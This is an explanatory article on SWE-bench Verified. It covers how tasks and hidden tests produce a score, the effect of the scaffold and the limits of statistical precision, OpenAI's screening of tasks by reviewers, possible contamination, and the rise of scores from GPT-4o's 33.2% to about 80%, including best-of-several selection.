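# SWE-bench Verified scores from August 2024 to GPT-5.2's 80%: the rise, the plateau and what it meant

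## How a SWE-bench Verified score is produced

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks for AI models that write software. Each task is built from a real bug report or feature request in an open-source Python project. A model's score is the percentage of tasks for which its code change passes a set of tests hidden from the model. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 with the academics who had created SWE-bench, an older and larger benchmark, and AI companies soon routinely reported their scores when they released new models. Scores rose from 33.2% at the start to about 80% at the end of 2025, then levelled off. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes that decision to flawed tests and to models having been trained on the tasks. Judging this explanation requires knowing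 how a score is produced and how much it can change for reasons unrelated to the model.

### The original SWE-bench

On GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, users report bugs by opening "issues". Developers submit fixes as "pull requests", which are bundles of proposed code changes. Well-run projects expect these bundles to include tests, small programs that check whether the code now behaves as it should. GitHub therefore already had thousands of publicly recorded problems, each with a working solution and an automatic check. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned these records into a benchmark.

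The team that built the original SWE-bench collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django and the algebra library sympy. They kept the 11,407 that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix, and kept a task only if the software installed properly and at least one test went from failing to passing. They also removed tasks whose tests call a function introduced by the fix, since there would be no way to know what the developer had named it. That left 2,294 tasks, each with the developer's own fix as the reference solution, or gold patch.

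The median task in the full SWE-bench has a description of 140 words and a codebase of nearly 1,900 files and 400,000 lines. The reference solution, called the gold patch, usually changes about 15 lines inside one function, and much of the difficulty is finding those lines. In 2023 the best-performing model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers judged fair.

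### One task, from issue to verdict

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a good task, taken from sympy. The issue concerns the function kernS, which turns text into a formula. A user reports that it crashes on "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code uses a variable named kern before assigning it a value. The report is a few lines long and includes the input that triggers the crash.

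The model receives this text and a copy of sympy as it stood just before the fix. It may change any file in the project. It does not receive the gold patch or the tests that grade its work. These hidden tests come in two groups. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. In the sympy task, the line the developer added checks that kernS, given "(2*x)/(x-1)", returns the formula 2x/(x−1). The pass-to-pass tests passed before the fix and must still pass afterwards, so they catch a patch that fixes one bug but causes another. The median task in the original SWE-bench has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

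The grading program resets the project to its old state, installs it, adds the hidden tests and applies the model's patch, a text file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. It then runs the tests and records whether each one passed. A test that is missing from the output counts as a fail. Every test in both groups must pass, so a patch that repairs the bug but breaks one older test scores zero. Technical failures can also lower the score, because a task whose environment failed to start still counts in the total, according to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*.

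The grader runs only the tests in the files that the original developer edited, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something elsewhere in the project. The tests also don't check whether the code is easy to maintain. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid four active maintainers of three of the projects to review patches that the grader had passed. The maintainers would have rejected many of them.

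### The scaffold

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to open files and run programs. This software, called the scaffold (or harness in many papers), gives the model instructions, runs the commands it writes, returns the output and prompts it for the next step.

In 2023 there was hardly any scaffold. A search program picked out files whose words matched the issue, and the model had to write its patch in one go. At one common setting, the search found none of the files that needed changing in almost half of the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the right files instead, its score rose from 1.96% to 4.8%.

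Modern scaffolds let the model search the project's files itself. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark on new models, describes its set-up on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. In its scaffold, the model takes one action at a time and sees the result before taking the next. It has one tool for running commands and two for editing files. A limit on tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) keeps a stuck run from continuing indefinitely. Epoch AI also cuts off network access and deletes the part of the project's history that came after the issue, because that history contains the human fix. In the prompt, it tells the model not to change the tests.

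In 2024 and 2025, a model's score depended heavily on its scaffold. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, got 33% from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 with their own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Some of the models they ran often failed to call the tools correctly, and so failed the task whether or not they could have fixed the bug. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 264 solved tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold, and 316 in a fuller one, a gap of more than ten points, though settings in the survey's sources do not always match. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026)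 cites outside monitoring that found swings of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Later evidence from 2026, on other benchmarks, suggests a smaller effect from the scaffold. *SWE-Serve* (2026) tested two strong models on only 53 tasks. Both scored 75.5% in the bare mini-SWE-agent scaffold, compared with 73.6% and 69.8% in their makers' own coding tools. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The task accounted for 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%.

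The scaffold's 0.3% share of the variance is for single attempts, where luck and task difficulty matter far more than anything else. Because each attempt either passes or fails, the scaffolds' average scores can still have a standard deviation of up to 2.7 points, compared with up to about 8 points for the models. A scaffold effect of that size matters on a leaderboard where the top entries are a point or two apart.

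A score therefore measures a model and a scaffold together. The full leaderboard on SWE-bench's website mixes all kinds of systems, including some that make several attempts and choose among them. For a fairer comparison of models, the site also has a "bash only" list, on which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, though results from versions 1 and 2 of that scaffold may not be comparable. When Epoch AI overhauled its own set-up in February 2026, the same models scored significantly higher. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines.

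### How precise a score is

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so each is worth 0.2 percentage points. A score of 80% means 400 solved tasks, and a one-point lead means five more tasks.

Would the same model lead by those five tasks on another 500 of the same kind? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible tasks. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. If a model solves a share p of the pool, the result on a single task is 1 or 0 with variance p(1 − p). The average over n independent tasks has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root of that. At 80% on 500 tasks:

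√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = √0.00032 ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points.

The 95% confidence interval around a score of 80% extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 76.5% to 83.5%. The standard error is smaller for scores near 0% or 100%. It is 2.1 points at GPT-4o's 33.2% and 1.0 point at 95%.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, which isn't quite true. Nearly half of them come from Django, and a model that knows Django well will tend to do well on all of those. Miller gives a correction for grouped questions, which tripled the standard error on one reading test. That factor can't be assumed to hold for SWE-bench Verified, but 1.8 points probably understates the standard error of a single run.

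If two models' scores are independent and each has a standard error of 1.8 points, the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × 1.8, or about 2.5 points. The gap would have to reach 5 points, or 25 tasks, to be significant at the usual 5% level.

But the results are not independent, because both models attempt the same tasks. A paired test sets aside the tasks that both solve or both fail and compares the models on the rest. Suppose model A solves 400 of the 500 tasks and model B solves 410. If B solves 30 tasks that A fails, and A solves 20 that B fails, the standard error of the difference is about √50/500, or 1.4 points, and the two-point lead could easily be chance. If the split is 12 against 2, the standard error falls to 0.7 points and the same lead is significant. The headline scores are identical in both cases, so readers need the task-by-task results to distinguish them.

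*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) made such paired comparisons across the entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. For two entries of similar strength, the standard error of the difference was roughly equal to that of a single score. At 80%, that is 1.8 points instead of the 2.5 for an unpaired comparison, so the threshold for a significant difference is about 3.5 points, or 18 tasks. A standard error of this size also implies that two typical systems at that level disagree on about 80 of the 500 tasks.

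Some of that disagreement is luck, since the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. This part averages out over repeated runs. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model. With one attempt per task, one run's lead over the other was 1.7 standard errors, which is not quite significant. Averaging over five successive checkpoints increased the lead to 3.5 standard errors. Averaging would probably help less with two models from rival companies, which differ in more ways than these runs did.

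### Plateau, ceiling and saturation

A plateau is a period in which the best scores hardly rise, whatever the cause.

The ceiling is the highest score a perfect solver could get without having seen the answers, given the flaws in the tasks. Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 that 5 to 10% of the tasks were invalid. If no correct fix could pass any of those, the ceiling would be between 90% and 95%. Scores can stall well below the ceiling because the remaining tasks are too hard for the models available at the time. If a model scores above the estimated ceiling, the estimate was too low, the model had help, such as a memorized gold patch, or it was very lucky.

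A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models, and the leaderboard looks the same whatever the cause. The models may be equally good. One may be better, but the tasks that would show it are broken, so both models fail them. Or the better model may solve a few more tasks, but a lead of five tasks is well within an error of 18.

Papers differ in how they use "saturation" and "ceiling". *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reserves "saturation" for cases where the top models are statistically alike and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If they are alike but not close to the ceiling, it uses "stagnation". The two conditions are hard to tell apart in practice because the paper has no independent measure of the ceiling and uses the highest score so far instead. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses "ceiling" to mean the gradual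 loss of information as models get through the easier tasks. In its model, a task is most informative about the best systems when its difficulty is close to the limit of what they can do.

Akhtar and colleagues also propose an index of saturation. It divides the gap between the first and fifth models by the standard error of that gap, then converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the models are indistinguishable. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied showed high or very high saturation. The index depends heavily on how it counts tasks. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, it treats a benchmark of n tasks as if it had only √n, so 500 tasks count as about 22. For five models spread between 77% and 80%, this gives an index of 0.94, or "very high" saturation. If all 500 tasks were counted, the index would be 0.26, or "low".

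Akhtar and colleagues attribute SWE-bench Verified's plateau to faults in the evaluation rather than the limits of the models. They rely on OpenAI's account for this, so theirs is not an independent finding.

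## August 2024: GPT-4o scores 33.2% on the new benchmark

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 because, it said, faulty tests in the original SWE-bench rejected correct fixes. This was also one of its complaints about SWE-bench Verified when it abandoned the benchmark in February 2026.

### Why OpenAI rebuilt SWE-bench

OpenAI was using SWE-bench as a safety test. In its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking catastrophic risks from its models, the ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy. If many of SWE-bench's tasks were impossible, a model would look less autonomous than it was, and OpenAI might rate its risk too low.

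In early August 2024 the best system on the public leaderboard solved 20% of the full SWE-bench. OpenAI found three faults in the benchmark that lowered scores. Some tests rejected correct fixes. Many issue descriptions were unclear about the problem or what a solution should do. The software environment sometimes failed to install properly, which made tests fail regardless of the patch. OpenAI credits Tao Lin with first pointing out many of these problems, and the developers of a scaffold called Agentless were working on them at the same time.

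The task scikit-learn-14520 shows how a test can be unfair. It comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and concerns TfidfVectorizer, a tool that turns documents into numbers. A user noticed that one of the tool's functions accepts a setting called "copy" but ignores it and always uses False. The user linked to the two relevant lines of code and asked whether they had missed something.

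The scikit-learn developers left the setting in place, still without effect, and made the library show a warning whenever someone uses it. A programmer could reasonably make the setting work or remove it instead, but the hidden test passes only if the warning appears with the right text, which begins "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22" and then specifies when support will end. The developers settled on this wording in the pull request discussion, which the model cannot see.

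The test is wide, meaning it checks for behaviour the description didn't ask for, in this case a warning. It is also narrow, meaning it requires an implementation detail the task didn't state, here the exact wording of that warning. A solution that made the "copy" setting work perfectly but didn't produce this wording would score zero.

### How 93 developers screened the tasks

OpenAI recruited 93 software developers with Python experience and had them review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the 2,294 in SWE-bench. Its engineers had first labelled 50 tasks with particular care, and applicants had to pass a test based on them. The reviewers did not need to know the projects beforehand, but they had time to become familiar with each one. Three reviewers judged each task independently.

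OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asked reviewers to picture an experienced engineer who has the code and the issue text but cannot ask anyone for clarification. Reviewers were not to open external links or read the discussion below the issue, since the model would have neither. They graded the description and the tests from 0 to 3 and explained each grade in writing.

| Label | Issue description | Tests |
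|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution requires | Accept every possible solution |
| 1 | Some gaps, but there is a sensible interpretation | Accept most correct solutions, but may reject unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague, with no clear picture of a successful solution | Reject some perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow, too broad, or aimed at something else |

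The instructions use scikit-learn-14520 as their example of a 2 for the description and of a 3 for the tests.

For each question, OpenAI kept the most severe of the three labels and discarded the task if that label was 2 or 3, so a single reviewer could rule out a task. It also discarded tasks if a reviewer reported another major problem. Tasks whose most severe label was 1 stayed in, so SWE-bench Verified has always contained some tests that might fail an unusual but correct fix.

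The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other problems. Since the first two figures add up to 99.4%, at least 31.1% of the tasks must have had both faults, which is more than four in five of those with unclear descriptions. The overlap makes sense because a test written for one reading of an ambiguous issue will reject solutions based on another.

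The 61.1% includes every task whose tests drew an objection from at least one of three reviewers. A typical reviewer objected to somewhere between 27% of tasks, if the reviewers objected independently of one another (1 − 0.73³ ≈ 0.611), and 61.1%, if they always agreed.

OpenAI's reviewers often disagreed. In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) measured the agreement in OpenAI's published labels with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.41 for the tests and 0.24 for the descriptions, while researchers usually want at least two thirds. OpenAI's reviewers may not have been unusually careless, since seven software researchers on Oliva's team agreed just as poorly when they spent about 882 hours applying the same rules to 840 tasks from another dataset. The team concluded that whether a description is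 clear, or a test adequate, is partly a matter of opinion.

Because reviewers often disagreed and a single objection could remove a task, OpenAI must have thrown out many usable tasks. OpenAI acknowledges this, calling the filter "likely to be overzealous". But low agreement also makes approval by three reviewers weaker evidence that a task is sound. A rough calculation assumes that each task has its own probability of drawing an objection, and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution fitted to both the 61.1% and the alpha of 0.41. On that model, a fourth reviewer would have objected to the tests of about one in eight of the tasks that the first three had passed. An objection doesn't prove that a task is flawed, but some flaws did get through. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes two typical mistakes in datasets labelled this way: reviewers approve descriptions that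 keep key information behind an external link, and tests that require an error message the description never gives.

The instructions also put much less emphasis on weak tests, which let an incomplete or wrong fix pass. No graded question covered them, so a reviewer who spotted a weak test could report it only by answering yes or no under "other issues". This fits OpenAI's concern at the time that scores were too low, since weak tests make them too high.

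### A benchmark of mostly short tasks

Reviewers also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. They were to assume that someone had clarified any vague descriptions. About 539 of the 1,699 tasks passed the screening. OpenAI included as many of the long ones as possible and filled the remaining places at random.

The resulting benchmark has 196 tasks of under 15 minutes and 45 of over an hour, which leaves 259 in between. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), a later paper by the SWE-bench team, gives a finer breakdown but lists 194 short tasks instead of 196. The last column shows the average number of lines changed in the gold patch, from Brand and Denain.

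| Estimated time | Share of the 1,699 reviewed tasks | Share of SWE-bench Verified | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 24.5% | 38.8% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 53.3% | 52.2% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19.4% | 8.4% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 2.8% | 0.6% | not given |

The screening removed a larger share of the long tasks than of the short ones, although nobody intended it to. About 377 of the reviewed tasks were estimated to take over an hour, and only 45 of those (12%) ended up in the benchmark, compared with about 37% of the shorter tasks. A longer fix involves more decisions, so its tests are probably more likely to require one that the issue never mentioned.

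The mix of task lengths affects how quickly scores can rise. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model solves every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. A model with a limit of 15 minutes would score 39%, and one with a limit of an hour would score 91%, so a fourfold increase in the length of task a model can handle would add 52 percentage points. Only 45 tasks would then remain to distinguish a model that can do an hour's work from one that can do a day's, and only three of those are estimated to take more than four hours.

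Real models have a less sharp limit. They fail some short tasks and solve some long ones, which smooths the curve. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) allows for this by estimating a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time. GPT-4o's horizon on SWE-bench Verified was about six minutes. The horizon on this benchmark doubled about every 70 days across successive models, compared with every seven months on the paper's own set of tasks. Fourfold growth is two doublings, so it would take under five months at the first rate and 14 months at the second.

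The researchers suspect that the 70-day figure is too fast because reviewers underestimated how long the easiest tasks take. When they had engineers do four tasks marked as under 15 minutes, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks marked as one to four hours took between two and three hours each. Six tasks are far too few to be conclusive, but if the pattern holds, the short and long tasks are closer in difficulty than their labels suggest, and scores could rise even faster once a model can do the short ones.

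### GPT-4o's 33.2%

OpenAI ran the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on the new benchmark once in each of several open-source scaffolds, using default settings or the closest documented ones. GPT-4o scored highest with Agentless, a scaffold with two main phases, finding the code that needs changing and then repairing it. It solved 166 tasks, or 33.2%. With SWE-agent, the scaffold from the SWE-bench team, it scored 23%, according to Brand and Denain.

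GPT-4o with Agentless had scored 16% on the original SWE-bench. The model was the same, so the score doubled because of the choice of tasks. The share of short tasks had grown, which was an obvious reason to suspect that OpenAI had merely removed hard tasks, and OpenAI wanted to show that it had removed unfair ones.

It therefore compared scores within each difficulty level, averaged over all the scaffolds. If the new benchmark differed only in having more easy tasks, the scores within each level should have stayed the same. On SWE-bench Lite, the easier subset, the overall score was higher but the scores within each level barely changed. On SWE-bench Verified, the scores within the levels rose too, most clearly in the two shortest categories, which have the most tasks.

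The larger share of short tasks in Verified can explain only part of GPT-4o's rise from 16% to 33.2%. A total score is the sum, over the difficulty levels, of each level's share of the tasks times the score on that level. From the original benchmark to Verified, the share of short tasks grew by a factor of about 1.6 and every other share shrank. If the scores within the levels had stayed the same, the total could have risen to about 26% at most, and only if GPT-4o had solved nothing but short tasks. At least seven points of the rise must therefore have another source.

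Unfair tests are the most likely explanation, but the check can't prove it. The time categories are broad, and the tasks reviewers flagged may also have been the harder ones within each category. A vague bug report takes more thought to resolve, and some of that thought involves skill that a benchmark should measure.

The two scores can also be used to estimate how GPT-4o did on the tasks that OpenAI discarded. If SWE-bench Verified is representative of the 31.7% of tasks that passed OpenAI's screening, then 16% = 0.317 × 33.2% + 0.683 × r, where r is the score on the discarded tasks. This gives an r of about 8%, so the discarded tasks were much harder to pass, as expected, but not all of them were impossible.

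### The leaderboard that month

When SWE-bench Verified was released, its highest score was already above GPT-4o's 33.2%. Martinez and Franch (2025) found in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* that the Verified leaderboard opened with entries from systems already on the Lite leaderboard and kept their original dates, so some entries predate the benchmark.

Amazon's coding assistant was one of the strongest systems that summer. AWS's *Reinventing the Amazon Q Developer agent for software development* reports that the agent scored 38.8% on Verified and 19.75% on the full set, up from 25.6% and 13.82% for the version released in May, and that it led the leaderboard for four weeks. Competition on the full set was close. CRUXEval's *swebench-test* page lists Honeycomb, dated 20 August, at 22.1%, Amazon's agent at 19.7%, Factory's at 19.3% and AutoCodeRover at 18.8%.

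A higher score appeared a week after the benchmark's release, but outside the leaderboard. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), the start-up Cosine had reached 43.8% on Verified and 30.08% on the full set with Genie, an assistant built on a version of GPT-4o given extra training on examples of software engineers at work. The leaderboard required entrants to document how their systems worked. Cosine refused, to protect its methods, but released Genie's solutions so that others could check them, as *Agentic Coding Strides Forward* explains. On 3 September the start-up Gru.ai passed Genie's score and took first place on the leaderboard with 45.2%, according to a company announcement, PR Newswire's *Gru.ai Ranks First in OpenAI's Latest SWE-Bench Verified Evaluation* (2024).

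Genie's result shows that GPT-4o could score well above 33.2%, since extra training and a different scaffold added more than ten points. OpenAI drew a similar lesson for its risk assessments from the differences between scaffolds, concluding that it has to repeat its evaluations because other people's work can raise a model's score after release.

The same calculation as for GPT-4o gives an estimate of how these other systems did on the tasks that the reviewers had rejected.

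| System | Full SWE-bench | SWE-bench Verified | Estimated score on discarded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with Agentless | 16% | 33.2% | 8% |
| Amazon Q Developer agent | 19.75% | 38.8% | 11% |
| Genie | 30.08% | 43.8% | 24% |

Genie scored only five points higher than Amazon's agent on Verified, but it apparently passed more than twice as many of the discarded tasks. If so, at least about a quarter of those tasks were passable, which supports OpenAI's admission that the filter was too strict. But Genie may also have passed some unfair tests because its model had already seen the answers.

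OpenAI wrote in its release post that models were "likely to be contaminated on the tasks", because the tasks come from public GitHub projects and language models train on text from the internet. It did not estimate how much this had added to GPT-4o's score. The human screening could not have helped, because reviewers judged whether a task was fair and could not know whether a model had read the solution. Brand and Denain point out that half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Public training datasets include GitHub issues and pull requests, so a model that had memorized the scikit-learn pull request, for example, could have produced the required warning word for word.

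## October 2024 to May 2025: the rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4

Seven weeks after the start-up Gru.ai reached 45.2%, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that scored 49.0%. Seven months later the best score was 72.7%. The table lists the models that raised the record when AI companies released them. It leaves out systems that attempt a task several times and submit the best result.

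| Release | Model | Score | Tools in the scaffold | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 49.0% | Shell, file editor | 500 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | Shell, file editor, planning tool | 500, with 11 counted as failures |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 69.1% | OpenAI's own editing and debugging tools | 477 |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | Shell, file editor | 500 |
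| 22 May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | Shell, file editor | 500 |

The record rose by 23.7 points in seven months, at a roughly steady pace of about 3.4 points a month. It rose by only about seven points over the next seven months, up to GPT-5.2.

The pace looks steady only if o3 is dated by its release. OpenAI had previewed the model in December 2024, with a score of 71.7% according to the newsletter Towards AI. If the preview counts, the record jumped by almost 23 points in two months and then gained one point in the next five. The release is the safer date, because the public could not run the December version and the released model scored lower. OpenAI also had more than one version of o3. Its system card, the safety report that accompanied the release, lists 71% for a "helpful-only" version, which was not trained to refuse harmful requests.

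Opus 4 costs five times as much per token as Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 4 scored higher by the equivalent of one task. That difference is too small to show which model is better at the benchmark's tasks.

Sonnet 4 still failed about a fifth of the easiest tasks. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Benchmark*, an independent comparison of models, put it at 65.0% overall and 80.9% on tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes, which implies about 55% on the longer ones. It solved one of the three tasks estimated to take more than four hours.

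### Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a shell and a file editor

Some of the strongest scaffolds of mid-2024, such as Agentless, took the model through stages fixed in advance. Anthropic instead gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a prompt and two tools and let it choose its own steps. One tool ran commands in a shell, a text interface for operating a computer, and the other viewed and edited files. A run ended when the model submitted its work or exceeded its context window, the 200,000 tokens it could take in at once.

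In Anthropic's example of a typical task, the model takes 12 steps. It looks through the project's folders, writes a short script to reproduce the reported bug, and runs it to confirm the error. Then it edits the source code and runs the script again to check that the error is gone. The prompt suggests an approach, but the model is free to choose the order. Many successful runs took hundreds of steps and more than 100,000 tokens.

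Anthropic put a lot of work into the two tools. The model sometimes got file locations wrong after moving to another folder, so the tools accept only full paths. To edit a file, the model supplies a piece of the old text and its replacement, and the tool makes the change only if the old text occurs exactly once. Otherwise the model gets an error message and can try again.

Anthropic also ran older models in this scaffold, which helps to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Claude 3 Opus scored 22.0%, according to Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026), a compilation of Anthropic's results. The first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.4%, according to the October announcement, as quoted in the newsletter Latent Space. The upgrade added 15.6 points with the same scaffold. Anthropic noticed that the new model corrected itself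 more often and tried several solutions where older models kept repeating a mistake. The comparison slightly favours the new model because Anthropic had optimized the scaffold for it.

Other scaffolds produced different scores with the same model. The open-source scaffold OpenHands reached 53.0% a week after the release, while Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists the model at 38.0%. That 15-point gap is about as large as the gain from the upgrade. Ganhotra (2024), in *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, compared OpenHands with Anthropic's set-up and found that OpenHands had kept Anthropic's prompt and added a system message, a set of standing instructions that precedes the task.

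The scaffold still mattered a great deal in late 2024, but it no longer had to be elaborate. A general-purpose model with two general-purpose tools had beaten the best specialised system by four points.

Anthropic's review of the failures suggests that some of the later gains could have come from better software environments and tools. In some failed tasks, the model behaved correctly but the environment was faulty. The model also had no way to view image files, which made tasks from the plotting library Matplotlib especially hard. In other tasks, the model made mistakes, such as patching a symptom when the code needed a deeper change. In still others, it solved the problem in a way the hidden tests didn't accept.

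### What drove the later gains

OpenAI credits much of o3's improvement to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a grader checks the results, and the training program adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. OpenAI used it to train o3 to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and to learn when and how to use tools. When it released o3, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had increased both the computing power for reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning per answer roughly tenfold, and that performance was still rising.

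It is hard to tell how much the reasoning contributed. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o1, scored 48.9%, about 20 points less than o3. But OpenAI changed the scaffold between the two models, from Agentless to its own tools, which let the model edit and debug in repeated steps.

Vals AI ran several OpenAI models in one scaffold, SWE-agent. GPT-4o scored 27.2%, GPT-4.1 scored 47.4% and o3 scored 49.8%. GPT-4.1 came within 3 points of o3, although it does not reason at length before answering. The scaffold may have suited o3 badly, since OpenAI's own figure for o3 is 19 points higher. Even so, GPT-4.1's 20-point gain over GPT-4o shows that a model could improve substantially on these tasks without long reasoning.

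Anthropic's results support this. Its Claude 4 models have an "extended thinking" mode that lets them reason at length. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) reports the higher of the scores with and without this mode for each benchmark, and on SWE-bench Verified the higher score was the one without it. *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1*, from Augment Code, a company that sells coding tools, likewise found no benefit from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode. A likely reason is that a model in a scaffold can already write some reasoning between commands, and running the code gives it information that more reasoning can't.

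Using more computation per task for longer runs also helped, up to a point. SWE-bench (2025) plotted how many tasks each model had solved by a given step, and Sonnet 4 kept gaining until about step 100. Successful runs tend to finish early, while failing ones continue until they hit a limit, so extra steps mostly go to runs that will fail anyway. OpenAI found that a context window of 256,000 tokens raised the score of o4-mini, a smaller model released with o3, by about 3%, and the score of o3 by less than 1%.

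The largest cause was probably training on similar software tasks, although the companies disclosed little about it. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* reports that the company shifted training away from mathematics and programming competition problems and towards the work businesses do with language models. *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps*, by the coding start-up Bloop, adds that Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4 specifically to use the shell and the file editor.

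OpenAI also trained a version of o3 for software engineering, called codex-1. ForgeCode, another maker of coding tools, listed codex-1 at 72.1% in a May 2025 comparison, three points above o3.

Software suits reinforcement learning because tests can grade each attempt automatically, and the kind of public projects that supplied SWE-bench's tasks can also supply training tasks. In May 2025 the SWE-bench team released SWE-smith, which helps others train models for this work. A model that has practised on thousands of such tasks has learned to find its way around an unfamiliar codebase, reproduce a bug and check a fix. These skills are useful, but its SWE-bench Verified score may overstate how well it does other kinds of programming.

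OpenAI's system card reports that o3 scored 44% on tasks drawn from changes that OpenAI's employees had made to the company's private code, also graded by hidden tests. That was 25 points below o3's score on SWE-bench Verified. The private tasks may be harder, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of practice, but it does show that a score near 70% on SWE-bench Verified did not carry over to OpenAI's own code.

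### One attempt or the best of several

Anthropic published two more scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 63.7% and 70.3%, in an appendix reprinted in Notebookcheck's *Anthropic launches smarter Claude 3.7 Sonnet AI that can play Pokémon Red*. To get the 70.3%, Anthropic had the model attempt each task several times and discarded the patches that broke the project's existing tests. A second model scored the remaining patches, and Anthropic submitted the highest-scoring one.

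The system did not use the hidden tests to make this selection. But the first step is a powerful filter, because many of the pass-to-pass tests are already in the project and the system can run them before submitting.

Repeated attempts help because a model's output varies from one run to the next. Suppose a model always solves half of the tasks, never solves a quarter, and has an even chance on the rest. Its average score for a single attempt is 62.5%. In eight attempts it will solve almost every even-chance task at least once (1 − 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.996), so a system that always picks a correct patch when there is one would score nearly 75%. A system that picks one of the eight patches at random would still average 62.5%.

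The gain thus depends on how well the system recognises a correct patch, as the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab explains in its account of CodeMonkeys. Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025) designed CodeMonkeys for repeated attempts from the start. In each attempt, the model writes a draft fix and a test script, runs the script and revises both.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores show how much selection can add. Eleven tasks did not run properly on Anthropic's machines. The main score counts them as failures, while the other two leave them out. Converting the percentages to numbers of tasks puts them on the same footing:

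| Method | Tasks solved | Share of 489 | Share of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | About 311.5 | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| Best of several | 344 | 70.3% | 68.8% |

The half task suggests that Anthropic averaged more than one run. The headline scores of 62.3% and 70.3% are eight points apart, but 1.4 of those points come from leaving out the 11 tasks. Selection accounts for the other 6.6 points, or about 32 tasks.

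When Anthropic launched Claude 4, it also reported scores with and without selection, this time on all 500 tasks. Selection raised Opus 4's score from 72.5% to 79.4% and Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%.

A chart that mixed the two kinds of score would distort the benchmark's history. It would show no progress between May 2025, when Sonnet 4 scored 80.2%, and the end of the year, when GPT-5.2 scored about the same. It would also make o3's 69.1% in April look like a decline from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 70.3% in February.

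Choosing among attempts is legitimate, and a company could offer it to customers, but it makes the score depend on the number of attempts and the quality of the selection as well as on the model. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts. Vals AI paid $1.24 per task for Sonnet 4, so ten attempts would cost about $12 per task, plus the cost of choosing among them.

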